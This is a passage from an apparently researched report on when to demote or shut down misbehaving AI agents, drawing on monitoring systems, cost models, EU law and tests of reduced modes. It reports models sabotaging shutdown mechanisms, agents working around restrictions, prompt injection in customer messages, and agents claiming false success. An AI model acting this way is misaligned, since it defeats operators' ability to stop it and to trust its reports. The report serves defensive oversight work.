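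In the procedure OpenAI described in August, people still made the decision. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, and the 30-minute limit mentioned earlier begins. OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of concern, so a dangerous agent could keep working for an hour if both steps took the full time. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

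OpenAI's process still included people in the autumn. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. In November the company announced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page describes as a way to "track and stop AI workloads".

Automatic shutdown would save most of that hour, which could be decisive against an agent breaking into another company. But it can act only on what the monitor detects. In a test of Anthropic's monitoring that Axios describes, the monitor missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight of the 40 every time. OpenAI believes its current system would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That is encouraging, but the company made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

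The other difficulty is that a false alarm interrupts every task the agent was doing if software shuts everything down by itself, whereas it takes only some staff time if a person can clear it within half an hour. This is one reason to reserve automatic shutdown for severe cases, as OpenAI intends.

Salesforce's MuleSoft division sells a product that limits this loss without demoting the agent. According to Axios, its Agent Kill Switch can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs. If the shop used it on one session, that customer would lose the agent entirely, but the agent would keep all its permissions in every other chat. This would work well against hidden instructions in one customer's message, but poorly against a wrong refund policy, because every other session would have the same fault.

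## When is reduced service better than a full shutdown?

Arthur's *The Kill Switch* (2026), a guide for teams that run AI agents, uses the main example of a support agent that starts approving refunds it should refuse. The guide lists four responses, from least to most disruptive: add a check that blocks refunds above a certain sum, return to the previous version of the agent's instructions, disable the refund tool while the agent keeps answering questions, or halt the agent. Arthur recommends the least disruptive response that works.

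Arthur sells monitoring and rollback software and, as it admits, no kill switch, so its ranking favours what it sells. The ranking is still sensible, but it is based only on disruption. A team also has to consider that a demoted agent can still do harm and that staff will need to review some of its work.

### The case for demotion

A customer service agent demoted to read-only mode can't issue refunds, but it can still tell customers where their parcels are. After a shutdown, employees have to answer every customer's questions while they are also sorting out the agent's bad refunds.

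A shutdown can also disrupt other software that depends on the agent, as with the shared payments subagent. The shop can limit the disruption by returning a "temporarily unavailable" message instead of letting each request time out, but the other software still can't finish its work.

Demotion also does less harm than a shutdown when the alarm is false, so an operator can act sooner. A manager who can choose only between full autonomy and a complete stop will want good evidence before cutting off thousands of customers, and the agent keeps paying out in the meantime. Agents can also compound a mistake by taking further actions based on it, as the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

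### The case against demotion

A demoted agent can still leak data and mislead people, and staff have to be paid to review its drafts. It can also confuse customers. Someone who got a refund in the chat last month may now be told that an employee will decide on her request, and she may phone or email to ask why. A notice that the chat is closed is less helpful but easier to understand.

Each reduced mode is also another configuration to maintain. The invented shop has six tools and five modes, which makes 30 settings. A seventh tool would add five more. The refusal messages and staff instructions have to match these settings.

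The most serious objection may be that demotion makes a fault easier to tolerate. Because a read-only agent still answers most customers, its operators feel less pressure to repair it than they would after a shutdown, and they can put off the repair while it keeps giving bad advice.

### A simple cost rule

An operator can compare the two responses by estimating the cost of each customer contact. Demotion is cheaper than a full shutdown if

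a × r + p × h < m

where

- a is the share of contacts that need a person while the agent is demoted,
- r is the cost of reviewing one of them,
- p is the chance that a contact with the demoted agent causes harm,
- h is the average cost of that harm, and
- m is the cost of handling a contact entirely by hand.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American shop gets 10,000 customer contacts a day and pays its staff $45 an hour. An employee takes 8 minutes to handle a contact by hand, which costs $6, and 1.6 minutes to review one the agent has prepared, which costs $1.20. While the agent is demoted, 30% of contacts need a person.

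Staff would then spend 80 hours a day on reviews, compared with 1,333 hours a day handling every contact after a shutdown. With eight-hour shifts, that is 10 people compared with 167.

Reviews cost 0.3 × $1.20 = $0.36 per contact. Demotion is therefore cheaper as long as the residual harm averages less than

$6 − $0.36 = $5.64 per contact

If each harmful contact costs $200, the result depends on how often harm occurs:

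| Chance of harm, p | Demotion, per contact | Full shutdown, per contact | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.36 + $2.00 = $2.36 | $6.00 | Demotion |
| 2.8% | $0.36 + $5.64 = $6.00 | $6.00 | Equal |
| 5% | $0.36 + $10.00 = $10.36 | $6.00 | Full shutdown |

The cost of each harmful contact matters just as much. If each leak of private records costs $5,000, demotion stops being worthwhile once about one contact in 900 causes a leak.

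### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that enough staff are available. A shop with four people on duty has 32 hours of staff time. After a shutdown, they could handle 240 of the 10,000 contacts, and the rest would wait in a very long queue. With a demoted agent, they could review 1,200 of the 3,000 cases that need a person while the agent answered the other 7,000 contacts.

A queue can be cheap, though, if the repair is quick. Arthur estimates that a team can restore earlier instructions in seconds if it stores them outside the application's code. The repaired agent can then answer the waiting customers itself, so the shop bears only the cost of the delay instead of $6 per contact. If the delay costs 50 cents per contact, demotion is cheaper only when residual harm is below 14 cents. A shop that knows which change caused the fault may do better to stop the agent, undo the change, check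 the result and restart.

The rule also assumes that staff make no errors. In the earlier example, 10% of the 3,000 daily drafts were wrong and reviewers caught 60% of those, so 120 bad messages went out each day. At $200 each, those messages would cost $2.40 per contact across all 10,000 contacts, over 40% of the $5.64 the shop can afford. Employees who handle cases by hand also make mistakes, so only the additional errors count against demotion.

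Demotion can cost less per day than a shutdown but more in total if it delays the repair. With a 1% chance of harm, demotion costs the shop $23,600 a day and a shutdown costs $60,000. But if a shutdown leads staff to repair the agent in two days, the total is $120,000, and a demotion that lasts into a sixth day costs more than that. The shop can prevent this by giving each demotion an expiry time, after which the agent stops unless a named person renews the demotion.

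### How much do drafts save?

The example assumes that a review takes a fifth as long as handling a contact by hand. Two large studies of customer-service staff suggest that this may be far too optimistic. The staff ran the conversations themselves and could use, edit or ignore an AI's suggestions, so neither study involved a demoted agent.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support workers at a large American software company, most of them in the Philippines. The final version was published in 2025, but the company introduced the AI tool, which gave workers suggestions, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. It used GPT-3, now a very old model. Workers with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour and followed 38% of its suggestions on average. Their chats, which had previously averaged 43 minutes, were 3.7 minutes shorter, and customer satisfaction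 did not clearly change.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. In a four-week experiment in early 2024, the company randomly gave some of 5,940 fairly new employees an assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1%. Many employees rarely used it, so Ni and colleagues also estimated that using it in every chat would shorten chats by 4.2%.

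The saving was small partly because identifying the problem took only about 36 seconds of an average chat of nearly eight minutes. Ni and colleagues explain that chats can run much longer because employees need approval for a solution from sellers or internal systems. A draft doesn't speed up that approval. The assistant also didn't give employees any new authority, and customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days, as 38% did. A read-only agent could have a similar weakness, because it can explain why a refund is late but can't issue the refund. If the customer comes back, the shop has to count another contact.

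The table applies these savings to the invented shop. "Some contacts" means staff review 30% and the agent answers the rest alone. "All contacts" means strict draft-only mode.

| Contacts reviewed | Assumed cost of a review | Staff hours a day | Break-even harm per contact | Break-even p if h = $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some | $1.20 (invented) | 80 | $5.64 | 2.8% |
| Some | $5.22 (15% more cases an hour) | 348 | $4.43 | 2.2% |
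| Some | $5.75 (4.2% less time) | 383 | $4.28 | 2.1% |
| All | $1.20 (invented) | 267 | $4.80 | 2.4% |
| All | $5.22 (15% more cases an hour) | 1,159 | $0.78 | 0.4% |
| All | $5.75 (4.2% less time) | 1,277 | $0.25 | 0.1% |

These conversions are rough because Alibaba's employees handled almost three chats at once, so a shorter chat doesn't save the same amount of staff time. Both systems are also much weaker than current models, which can look up the order and draft a whole case instead of suggesting an opening. A modern agent might reduce review time considerably if staff don't have to repeat its lookups to check them.

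Even so, the table shows that the financial case for demotion depends mostly on answers that nobody checks. If drafts saved no time, the shop could still tolerate $4.20 of harm per contact when the agent answers 70% of customers alone, about three quarters of the original $5.64. If the shop doesn't trust unchecked answers and moves to strict draft-only mode, its staff costs may be close to those of a full shutdown.

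The number of contacts that would need a person is also uncertain. At Alibaba, 56.5% of the chats that reached employees concerned exchanges, returns, refunds, repairs or shipping fees, many of which presumably required some action. But a chatbot had already dealt with the easier requests, so the share among all contacts was probably lower. There is also no good count of how support agents divide their work between reading, drafting and acting, and Stein's figures on published tools cover every kind of software, not just customer support. A shop can get a better estimate from its own logs by counting the conversations in which the agent used a write tool.

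### Who reviews, and what happens when the drafts stop

Savings also depend on who does the reviewing. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36% more issues per hour with the tool. The most skilled workers did not get significantly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. At Alibaba, access to the assistant lowered the customer ratings of the best-rated fifth of employees by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. These employees spent more time in other chats when they used it, which may explain the drop.

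In an incident, a manager would probably call in the most experienced people, who seem to benefit least from drafts. The shop could give them the difficult cases from the start and give the agent's drafts to newer colleagues, who would need clear instructions on which cases to pass on because they are less likely to recognise an unusual fault.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also studied unexpected outages of the tool, which are like small shutdowns. During them, workers who had already used the tool still finished chats about 15% to 25% faster than they had before they got it. The gain was larger for workers who had used the tool longer, and it didn't appear among those who had mostly ignored its suggestions. The estimates are noisy because outages were rare.

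This suggests that switching off a drafting tool may do little damage if people have been handling customers all along. It is less reassuring for a shop whose agent has worked alone for a year, because its employees haven't had practice handling customers.

### Acting on weak evidence

The cost rule can also show how sure a shop must be before it acts. Let q be the probability that the agent is faulty. Suppose that a healthy agent with full autonomy costs nothing per contact, while a faulty one causes $200 of harm in one contact out of ten, or $20 on average. Demoting a faulty agent halves the harm to $10. The expected costs per contact are then:

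- Full autonomy: 20q
- Demotion: 0.36 + 10q
- Full shutdown: 6

If a shutdown is the only alternative, the shop should wait until the probability of a fault reaches 30%, when the expected harm per contact ($20 × 0.3) equals the $6 cost of a shutdown. If it can demote the agent, it should do so at 3.6%. Above 56%, a shutdown is cheapest, because a fault still does $10 of harm per contact after demotion.

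An operator can sensibly demote an agent on suspicion, investigate, and shut it down if the suspicion proves correct. The shutdown may be unnecessary if demotion removes more of the harm. If demotion leaves only $2 of harm per contact, it costs less than a shutdown even when the shop is certain of the fault.

The low threshold also makes demotion well suited to automation. A false alarm that lasts a day would cost the shop about $3,600 in reviews, while a false shutdown would cost $60,000. But if the software demoted the agent every afternoon, staff would soon start restoring its permissions without checking, so the shop should track how many alarms are false.

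### What the law and official guidance require

The strictest stop requirement that might affect an operator in Europe is in the EU's AI Act, but it covers only systems the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone high-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A shop's agent that answers questions about coats probably isn't high-risk, but one that screens job applicants or decides who may buy on credit could be.

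The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to make human oversight possible. As appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state".

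Removing an agent's tools is a way to intervene, and the word "or" leaves some room to argue that it is enough. That reading would be risky because the sentence ends with a halt, and a demoted agent is still running. A provider would be safer offering both this control and one that halts the agent. The phrase "safe state" also matters, because an agent that halts halfway through a refund can leave the customer's record wrong.

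Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system has a separate duty to suspend use if it has reason to think that the system, used as instructed, may present a risk as the Act defines it (broadly, a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights). It must also inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

Demotion probably wouldn't satisfy this duty. Suppose a recruitment agent rejects qualified applicants because of their age, and the employer stops it from sending rejections but keeps its rankings. Staff would still be using the system, and its rankings could still lead to unfair rejections. Having an employee send the rejections doesn't remove the legal concern, because Article 14 expressly covers systems that only provide information or recommendations for people's decisions, and requires measures to help those people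 stay aware of automation bias.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the stand-alone uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law, they begin on 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

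In the United States, the closest guidance for agents is the University of California, Berkeley's voluntary Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile. Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues published it in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). It recommends automatic emergency shutdowns when an agent crosses set thresholds, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards to keep the agent from bypassing either, according to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*.

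The profile also recommends giving agents only the permissions they need and defining levels of autonomy. Both fit well with demotion, but an operator who could only demote an agent would not be following the profile's advice on shutdown. The earlier guidance from Australian, American and other security agencies also combines automatic restrictions with stopping by default in uncertain situations.

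The article from Stanford Law School criticises the profile for treating shutdown as stopping a single agent, when its subagents may keep running. The objection is sound and applies equally to demotion, although the article also promotes its author's own list of controls. The article reports that the profile cites tests in which models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms 79 times out of 100. An operator should therefore put both the shutdown and demotion controls in software that the agent can't change.

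### Choosing a response

The shop should usually give more weight to how easily it can undo the harm than to how sure it is of the cause. A wrong delivery note takes a few minutes to correct, so the agent can keep working while the shop investigates. If money is going to strangers' accounts, every hour of investigation may add losses that nobody can recover. For misrouted payments, TechTarget suggests disabling the agent and blocking all its access to other software until staff restore a configuration that worked. It considers a complete stop excessive for a slight drift in data or an unplanned bill.

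The table applies this reasoning to the faults that have come up so far. "Known" means staff have reproduced the fault and can explain it, not just that they have a plausible theory. If a case fits two rows, the shop should choose the stricter response. A legal duty to suspend use overrides the table.

| Fault | Cause | Can the shop undo the harm? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent edits delivery notes wrongly | Known or unknown | Yes, easily | Remove the editing tool and keep the rest |
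| A software error sends each refund twice | Known | Partly, if customers return the money | Remove the refund tool and let the agent answer |
| The agent grants bad refunds | Unknown | Partly | Move to strict draft-only mode with a short deadline, and stop the agent if staff can't find the cause or keep up with reviews |
| A recent change to the instructions broke the agent | Known | Yes, if staff act quickly | Stop briefly, restore the old instructions, test and restart |
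| The agent misstates the returns policy | Known | Partly, because the shop may have to honour promises | Send a fixed message on returns until staff correct the policy text |
| One customer's message contains hidden instructions | Known, and limited to one chat | Partly | End that session, remove the message and check other chats |
| Hidden instructions may have reached many chats | Unknown | No, if data has left | Stop the agent and cut off its access to data |
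| The agent reveals other customers' records | Known, and limited to one lookup | No | Withdraw the lookup and clear stored results before the agent answers anyone |
| The agent reveals other customers' records | Unknown | No | Full shutdown |
| Payments go to the wrong accounts | Known or unknown | Rarely | Full shutdown and a block on its payment credentials |
| The agent works around a restriction | Known or unknown | Unclear | Full shutdown, including subagents and queued jobs |

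## Are reduced modes tested as thoroughly as full autonomy?

Developers probably test read-only and draft-only modes less thoroughly than full autonomy, but no published survey or audit appears to compare the two. The indirect evidence comes from a survey of agent teams, test suites for agents, and older studies of ordinary software. Most of it suggests that developers mainly test the configuration they use every day.

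### What agent teams test

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that had agents in real use and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in production or in a pilot. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known right answers) and relied on live comparisons, user feedback and monitoring. Of the survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% had people check the agent's output.

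Pan and colleagues report nothing about testing agents with reduced permissions, but a team without a benchmark for its agent's normal mode is unlikely to have one for an emergency mode. User feedback and monitoring can't reveal faults in a mode that no one has used yet.

For some agents, read-only is the normal mode. One team's agent investigates faults in the company's systems and writes bug reports for engineers but can't change anything itself, so its users test read-only mode every working day. A shop that launched its agent read-only and added refunds later has also tested that mode, though perhaps not since it last changed the model or the instructions. Another team had to keep older models running because newer ones could break its agent's workflows, so test results from before an upgrade may no longer hold.

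Many respondents to the 2025 survey came from the researchers' own networks, so the sample probably leans towards capable teams. This makes the lack of benchmarks more striking.

A newer checklist for agents also leaves out reduced modes. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates a released version of an agent on 40 capabilities and gives it 0 to 7 stripes. The capabilities include an emergency stop, runs that a person can interrupt, and permissions limited to the current task. None of the 40 covers whether the agent still works properly after somebody removes some of its permissions. In the version of the checklist that the researchers applied, having an emergency stop can raise a release's score, but lacking one can't lower it.

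Levels above two stripes require evidence from runs. Naik and colleagues assessed 30 public agent projects using only code and documentation, so none could earn more than two. Seventeen earned one stripe, one earned two, and the judges couldn't settle the other 12. The developers may still have tested their agents, but the results show how little a buyer can learn about an agent's safeguards from its published code. For instance, the code may include an approval step that a setting switches off in production.

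### Why rarely used software modes fail

Ordinary software has the same problem, and researchers have studied it for longer. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92% of those, the software detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly.

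Simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures. In 35%, the mistakes were trivial. Some handlers only wrote to a log. Others shut down the whole cluster of servers for far too many kinds of error, or still contained a programmer's note to finish them later. These were mature products whose developers already used automatic bug finders and random error injection.

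Yuan and colleagues studied only failures, so their figures don't show how often error handling works. They also studied databases and similar systems, not agents. But configuration changes helped trigger 23% of all 198 failures, and most of those were valid changes that turned on features people may rarely use. Demoting an agent is also a valid switch to a rarely used configuration. 77% of the failures needed more than one event, usually in a particular order, so a demotion that works on an idle agent may therefore fail on one that is halfway through a refund.

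Amazon's engineers go further and avoid rarely used modes where they can. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains why the company almost never builds fallbacks, which are second ways of getting a result when the usual one fails. Its main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show shipping speeds, which each web server read from a cache, a local store of recent answers. If the cache failed, the server queried the main database instead. This worked for months, until the caches all failed at about the same time and every server queried the database at once. The database locked up, and the whole website went down, along with Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which also depended on it. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see shipping speeds.

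Switching to draft-only mode could overload a shop's reviewers in much the same way. A test with a single refund wouldn't reveal this, just as a test with one failed cache wouldn't have revealed Amazon's problem.

AWS prefers to avoid fallbacks by making the main system more reliable, or by letting a request fail and leaving the caller to handle it. For an agent, letting requests fail amounts to a full shutdown. If a fallback is essential, AWS recommends using it regularly in production so that it becomes as dependable as the normal route. The argument against fallbacks applies only partly to demotion, because a fallback exists to keep a service available, while demotion is mainly meant to stop harm. A read-only mode that still lets refunds through is dangerous, whereas slow answers are only a nuisance. AWS's advice to use fallbacks regularly is therefore more relevant to demotion than its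 advice to avoid them.

### How Meta tests switching features off

Meta follows something close to that advice. *Defcon* (Meza, Gowda and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that switches off less important features of Facebook, Instagram and Messenger when demand threatens to exceed computing capacity. For example, comments can appear in chronological order instead of being ranked by a model. Engineers mark the features that can be switched off, and staff switch them off in groups. Level 4 is normal service, and levels 3, 2 and 1 aim to cut a product's demand by 5%, 10% and 20%.

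Meta tests these reduced levels on real users, at several scales:

| Test | Who or what it affects | How long or how often |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of normal service with the three reduced levels | 0.01% to 2% of users | 15 minutes to 36 hours |
| Comparison on randomly chosen servers | A very small number of servers | 5 to 15 minutes, weekly |
| Full test of one service | All users | Quarterly |
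| Combined test of several products | All traffic in the published example | A short time, regularly |

The small tests show early whether a switch works and what users do without the feature. The large ones check whether the small tests predicted the savings correctly. The combined tests matter because products share services, so switching off features in several products at once can have effects that testing each product alone would not show.

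Some effects would have been hard to predict. People spent 11% less time in the app when Meta applied the strictest level to a whole product, but they watched 2.4% more video when it applied that level to one feature, apparently because they had switched to something else. Customers of a demoted agent might similarly start phoning instead, and the shop would find this out only by trying the reduced mode.

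Meza and colleagues report that Defcon, Meta's system for reducing service when traffic is too high, helped the company avoid dozens of overloads in three years. On 27 October 2022, staff switched on one level at about 6:35 in the morning and a stricter one 40 minutes later, then restored normal service at around 8:00. Meza and colleagues work for Meta and were evaluating their own system, which deals with excess traffic rather than misbehaviour. The practice of giving a small share of real users the reduced service before an emergency does carry over to agents.

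### A broken tool and a withdrawn permission

Researchers do test agents under failure, mostly by fault injection. But nearly all of these tests are about tools that break. The right response to a broken tool can be the wrong response to a permission that somebody has withdrawn on purpose:

| | The payment service is down | The shop has withdrawn the refund permission |
|---|---|---|
| Try again | Sensible after a short wait | Useless if the block works, harmful if it doesn't |
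| Use another tool | Often sensible | Defeats the demotion |
| Finish the refund | Yes, if possible | No |
| Tell the customer | The refund is delayed | An employee will decide |
| Return to normal | Automatically, once calls succeed | Only when the responsible staff restore the permission |

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, in a total of 1,280 runs. The faults were timeouts, request limits, incomplete responses and changed data formats. A run succeeded if the agent reached the required final state. The simpler of two agent designs recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the more elaborate one from 35 of 52. The experiment used two models that are now old, and none of the faults involved withdrawing a permission.

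*ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) includes tasks in which the agent is refused permission, but its scoring is better suited to broken tools. Its 6,800 tasks cover five types of fault. The three agents tested completed about half of the tasks with timeouts and none of those with authorisation faults. These agents were simple rule-based programs, so the result isn't evidence about language models, but it does illustrate a problem with the scoring. A task counts as a success only when every required change has been made, so an agent that correctly stops and reports that it lacks permission fails. A developer who improves an agent's score on the authorisation tasks might therefore be training it to get around a demotion.

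Of the published test suites, *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) is the most useful for testing demotion. It records an agent's run with working tools, then repeats the run with one tool response changed. If the agent fails, the developer can apply a fix and rerun the same fault. The suite has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. When a tool denies permission, the agent passes if it reports the denial and doesn't attempt a workaround, which is also what an operator would want after a demotion. Three of the five agents tested passed all ten permission-denial scenarios, one passed nine, and one passed five.

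Mazumder and Lia's fixes assume that the tool is broken. They added automatic retries, which improved the weakest agent's results on timeouts, errors and denied permissions because the tool worked when the agent tried again. After a demotion, a successful retry would mean that the block had failed. AgentCheck also changes one response at a time, while a demotion usually withdraws several tools together.

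Advice for live systems can cause the same confusion. AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* suggests cutting off a tool when, for example, half of its calls fail within 60 seconds, and trying it again after 30 seconds. In the meantime, the agent can use a substitute tool. This works well for an unreliable payment service, but if the shop's software handles a withdrawn permission the same way, it could retry the refund tool every 30 seconds or switch to another one. The shop should label a withdrawn permission differently from a failed tool, and test that the fallback software doesn't retry or replace a tool whose permission was withdrawn.

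### How a test can mislead

A test of a reduced mode can produce an accurate number that leads people to the wrong conclusion. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran 1,191 tests in *SSCBench* with injected faults on agents that handle shop orders and airline bookings. In one kind of fault, the agent asks to change a booking, and the tool reports success but changes nothing. A refund tool that an operator disabled incorrectly might also report success without issuing a refund.

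Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs in the main analysis. Only 17 of those 101 agents had seen the unchanged booking before they first relied on the report. Another 27 saw it afterwards, and 57 never saw it. Most of these agents therefore failed to check the booking before relying on the report. A shop could address this by having its software read the record back after every change. But an agent that has seen the contrary record and still reports success needs a better model or an independent check on its replies.

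The result also depended on small details of the tools. When he and colleagues removed a cue that had led some agents to check the booking again, agents did so before or after their claim in 18 of 115 runs instead of 61, and relied on the false report in all 115 instead of 76. So the shop should test with the exact messages its live tools return, because a tidier test message might contain a hint that the real one lacks.

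Judging a run only by its last message can also miss failures. Of the 27 agents that saw the true booking too late, 26 had dropped the false claim by the end. A grader who read only the last message would pass those 26, although they had already acted on the claim or repeated it to the user. If the shop's agent tells a customer that her €80 is on its way and corrects itself three messages later, she may already have left the chat.

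### AWS's guidance on degraded agents

AWS has published some of the most detailed advice on running agents in a degraded state. AWS's *Graceful degradation and configuration management* describes five levels of maturity:

| Level | How the organisation handles degraded service |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Staff switch to it by hand, if at all. Settings are part of the agent's code, and monitoring covers only whole requests. |
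| 2. Emerging | Responses follow a script, but operators start them. Settings are in one place, though staff manage them by hand. |
| 3. Defined | Software checks settings and introduces changes gradually. Monitoring covers each stage of the agent's work. |
| 4. Proactive | Combined alarms trigger degraded service automatically. Other alerts warn when copies of the agent run different settings. |
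| 5. Optimized | Teams refine the rules using operating data, and share benchmarks of how well degraded service works. |

These levels mostly concern overload, memory and settings, and how fast an organisation responds. They still matter for demotion because a copy of the agent that missed the new settings would keep paying refunds. Benchmarks of the degraded service itself appear only at level 5, so a company could, as the levels are described, reach level 4 with a fast, automatic switch into a mode whose answers nobody has checked.

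AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* lists never testing recovery under realistic conditions as a common mistake and rates the risk of neglecting automated recovery as high. It recommends quarterly exercises in which teams deliberately cause failures outside production. It also warns against recovery measures that work separately but fail together, and against lowering quality without telling users.

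AWS's older article recommends regular use in production, while this guidance limits the exercises to non-production systems. A shop needs both, because it shouldn't experiment with duplicate payments on real customers, but it can't learn from a test system how its employees cope with a real queue.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose an operator can remove the agent's permissions to send, edit and refund separately. That gives

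2³ = 8 configurations

one of which is full autonomy. If the operator can also remove drafting, there are 16.

A clean result is stronger evidence when it comes from more tests. The table uses the earlier formula for trial refunds, again at 95% confidence, and applies the result to the 10,000 daily contacts in the cost example.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Bad contacts a day at that rate |
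|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,391 |
| 38 | 7.6% | 758 |
| 106 | 2.8% | 279 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |

A team that runs 300 tests in full autonomy and 20 in a reduced mode therefore knows far less about the reduced mode, even if every test passes. A fault that affects 3% of conversations would go undetected in 20 tests more than half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54), but in 300 tests only about once in 9,000 attempts. Spreading 300 tests evenly over the eight configurations doesn't help much, because each gets only about 38.

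In the cost example, demotion was cheaper than shutdown as long as fewer than about 2.8% of contacts caused $200 of harm. Establishing a rate that low takes about a hundred clean tests (the row with 106 tests), so a shop with only 20 tests of its read-only mode would be guessing if it chose that mode over a shutdown.

These limits assume that each test is a fresh example of what customers ask. Running the same 20 requests 15 times gives 300 results but reveals little about requests that aren't on the list. The same caution applies to published suites. An agent that passes all ten of AgentCheck's denied-permission scenarios could still have a failure rate of up to 26%. AgentStripes requires at least 20 hidden-instruction attacks, each repeated at least five times. Repetition is a good way to catch an inconsistent agent, but a test can meet this requirement with only 20 different attacks.

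One failure in 300 tests raises the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%. If the shop then repairs the fault, it needs new tests, because the old ones were run on the agent before the repair.

Running 300 tests on each of the eight configurations would take 2,400 tests. If a person needs two minutes to check each result, that is 80 hours of work. The shop can halve this by offering its operators only four settings: full autonomy, no refunds, strict draft-only and read-only. An operator who wants another combination in an emergency would choose the nearest stricter setting that the shop has tested.

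### A test plan for the shop's agent

The shop should test each reduced mode, the switch into it, and the return from it. The numbers below are a starting point for each mode. Tests that could move money should run in a copy of the system with dummy accounts.

| What the shop needs to know | Test | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Do blocked actions stay blocked? | Send every forbidden request directly with the agent's credentials, then through subagents, the browser and queued jobs | Nothing changes in any outside system |
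| Does the agent admit what it can't do? | 300 varied conversations in which a customer wants a blocked action, some with an insistent customer | No false claim at any point, and a correct next step |
| Do answers keep their quality? | 300 questions that need only reading, asked in full autonomy and again in the reduced mode | No meaningful drop in correct answers |
| Is demotion midway through a job safe? | Interrupt a refund after each step, and again while the payment request is under way | Records are true, and staff receive the unfinished case |
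| Can reviewers handle the load? | A drill with the usual staff, a realistic number of drafts and 50 planted errors | The queue stays short enough, and the catch rate meets a target set beforehand |
| Does restoration send anything twice? | Restore permissions with a backlog that includes duplicates, cancelled returns and refunds already paid by hand | No return pays out more than the customer is owed |

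The blocking tests should bypass the model, because if the agent itself declines to issue a refund, the test doesn't show whether the payment service might have accepted the request. The testers should also send each request once in full autonomy, where it ought to succeed. Otherwise a typing error in the test could look like a working block. They should compare the complete list of permissions before and after the switch, since the role that OpenAI assigned by mistake in 2025 added a feature in some workspaces while removing others.

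Software enforces these blocks, so the same request should get the same answer each time, and one test per route is usually enough until something changes. But the blocks may not take effect immediately, so after a demotion the shop should repeat the requests every minute or so until all of them fail, then record how long that took.

The honesty tests need the larger sample because a model's replies vary. *The Agent Degraded-Mode Spec Is the Document You Didn't Write*, a tianpan.co opinion piece without data, usefully suggests building such tests by pairing each customer request with a specific failure and writing down the acceptable response in advance. For a demotion, the pair might be "Where is my €80?" and a withdrawn refund permission. A grader can then compare every claim in the conversation with the payment records.

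Asking the same questions in both modes makes small losses in answer quality easier to see. Suppose that, out of 300 questions, the agent gets 12 right only in full autonomy and three right only in read-only mode. The net loss is nine answers, or 3 percentage points. If the modes were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the shop should look at the 12 questions. The failures may share a cause. For example, the agent may refuse general questions about coats because its only remaining tool looks up orders.

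The interruption test has to demote the agent at every step of a job because, as in the coat example, the damage depends on how far the refund has got. Testing demotion only between jobs would miss this damage.

The reviewer drill is the hardest to replace with software. With 3,000 drafts in an eight-hour day, four employees would each have about 38 seconds per draft, a quarter of the time the Dutch clinicians spent on a reply. An hour's drill would make the problem obvious, give staff some practice before an incident, and provide a measured catch rate for the shop's cost estimate.

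Once the agent has passed in the test system, the shop can copy Meta and put 1% of real conversations, or 100 contacts a day, into read-only mode. If 30 of them need an employee for 1.6 minutes each, that would take 48 minutes of staff time a day. After three days the shop would have 300 real examples, though someone would still have to check the agent's answers. Customers in the sample would wait longer for a refund, so the shop should leave out anyone with an urgent problem.

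The plan needs repeating whenever the model, instructions or tools change. Naik and colleagues apply the same rule to their ratings, which lapse with each new release. A team that updates its agent every week can't hold a staff drill each time, but it can rerun the blocking tests automatically, along with a smaller set of conversations. It can save the full plan for new models and a quarterly exercise.

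### Do less powerful modes need fewer tests?

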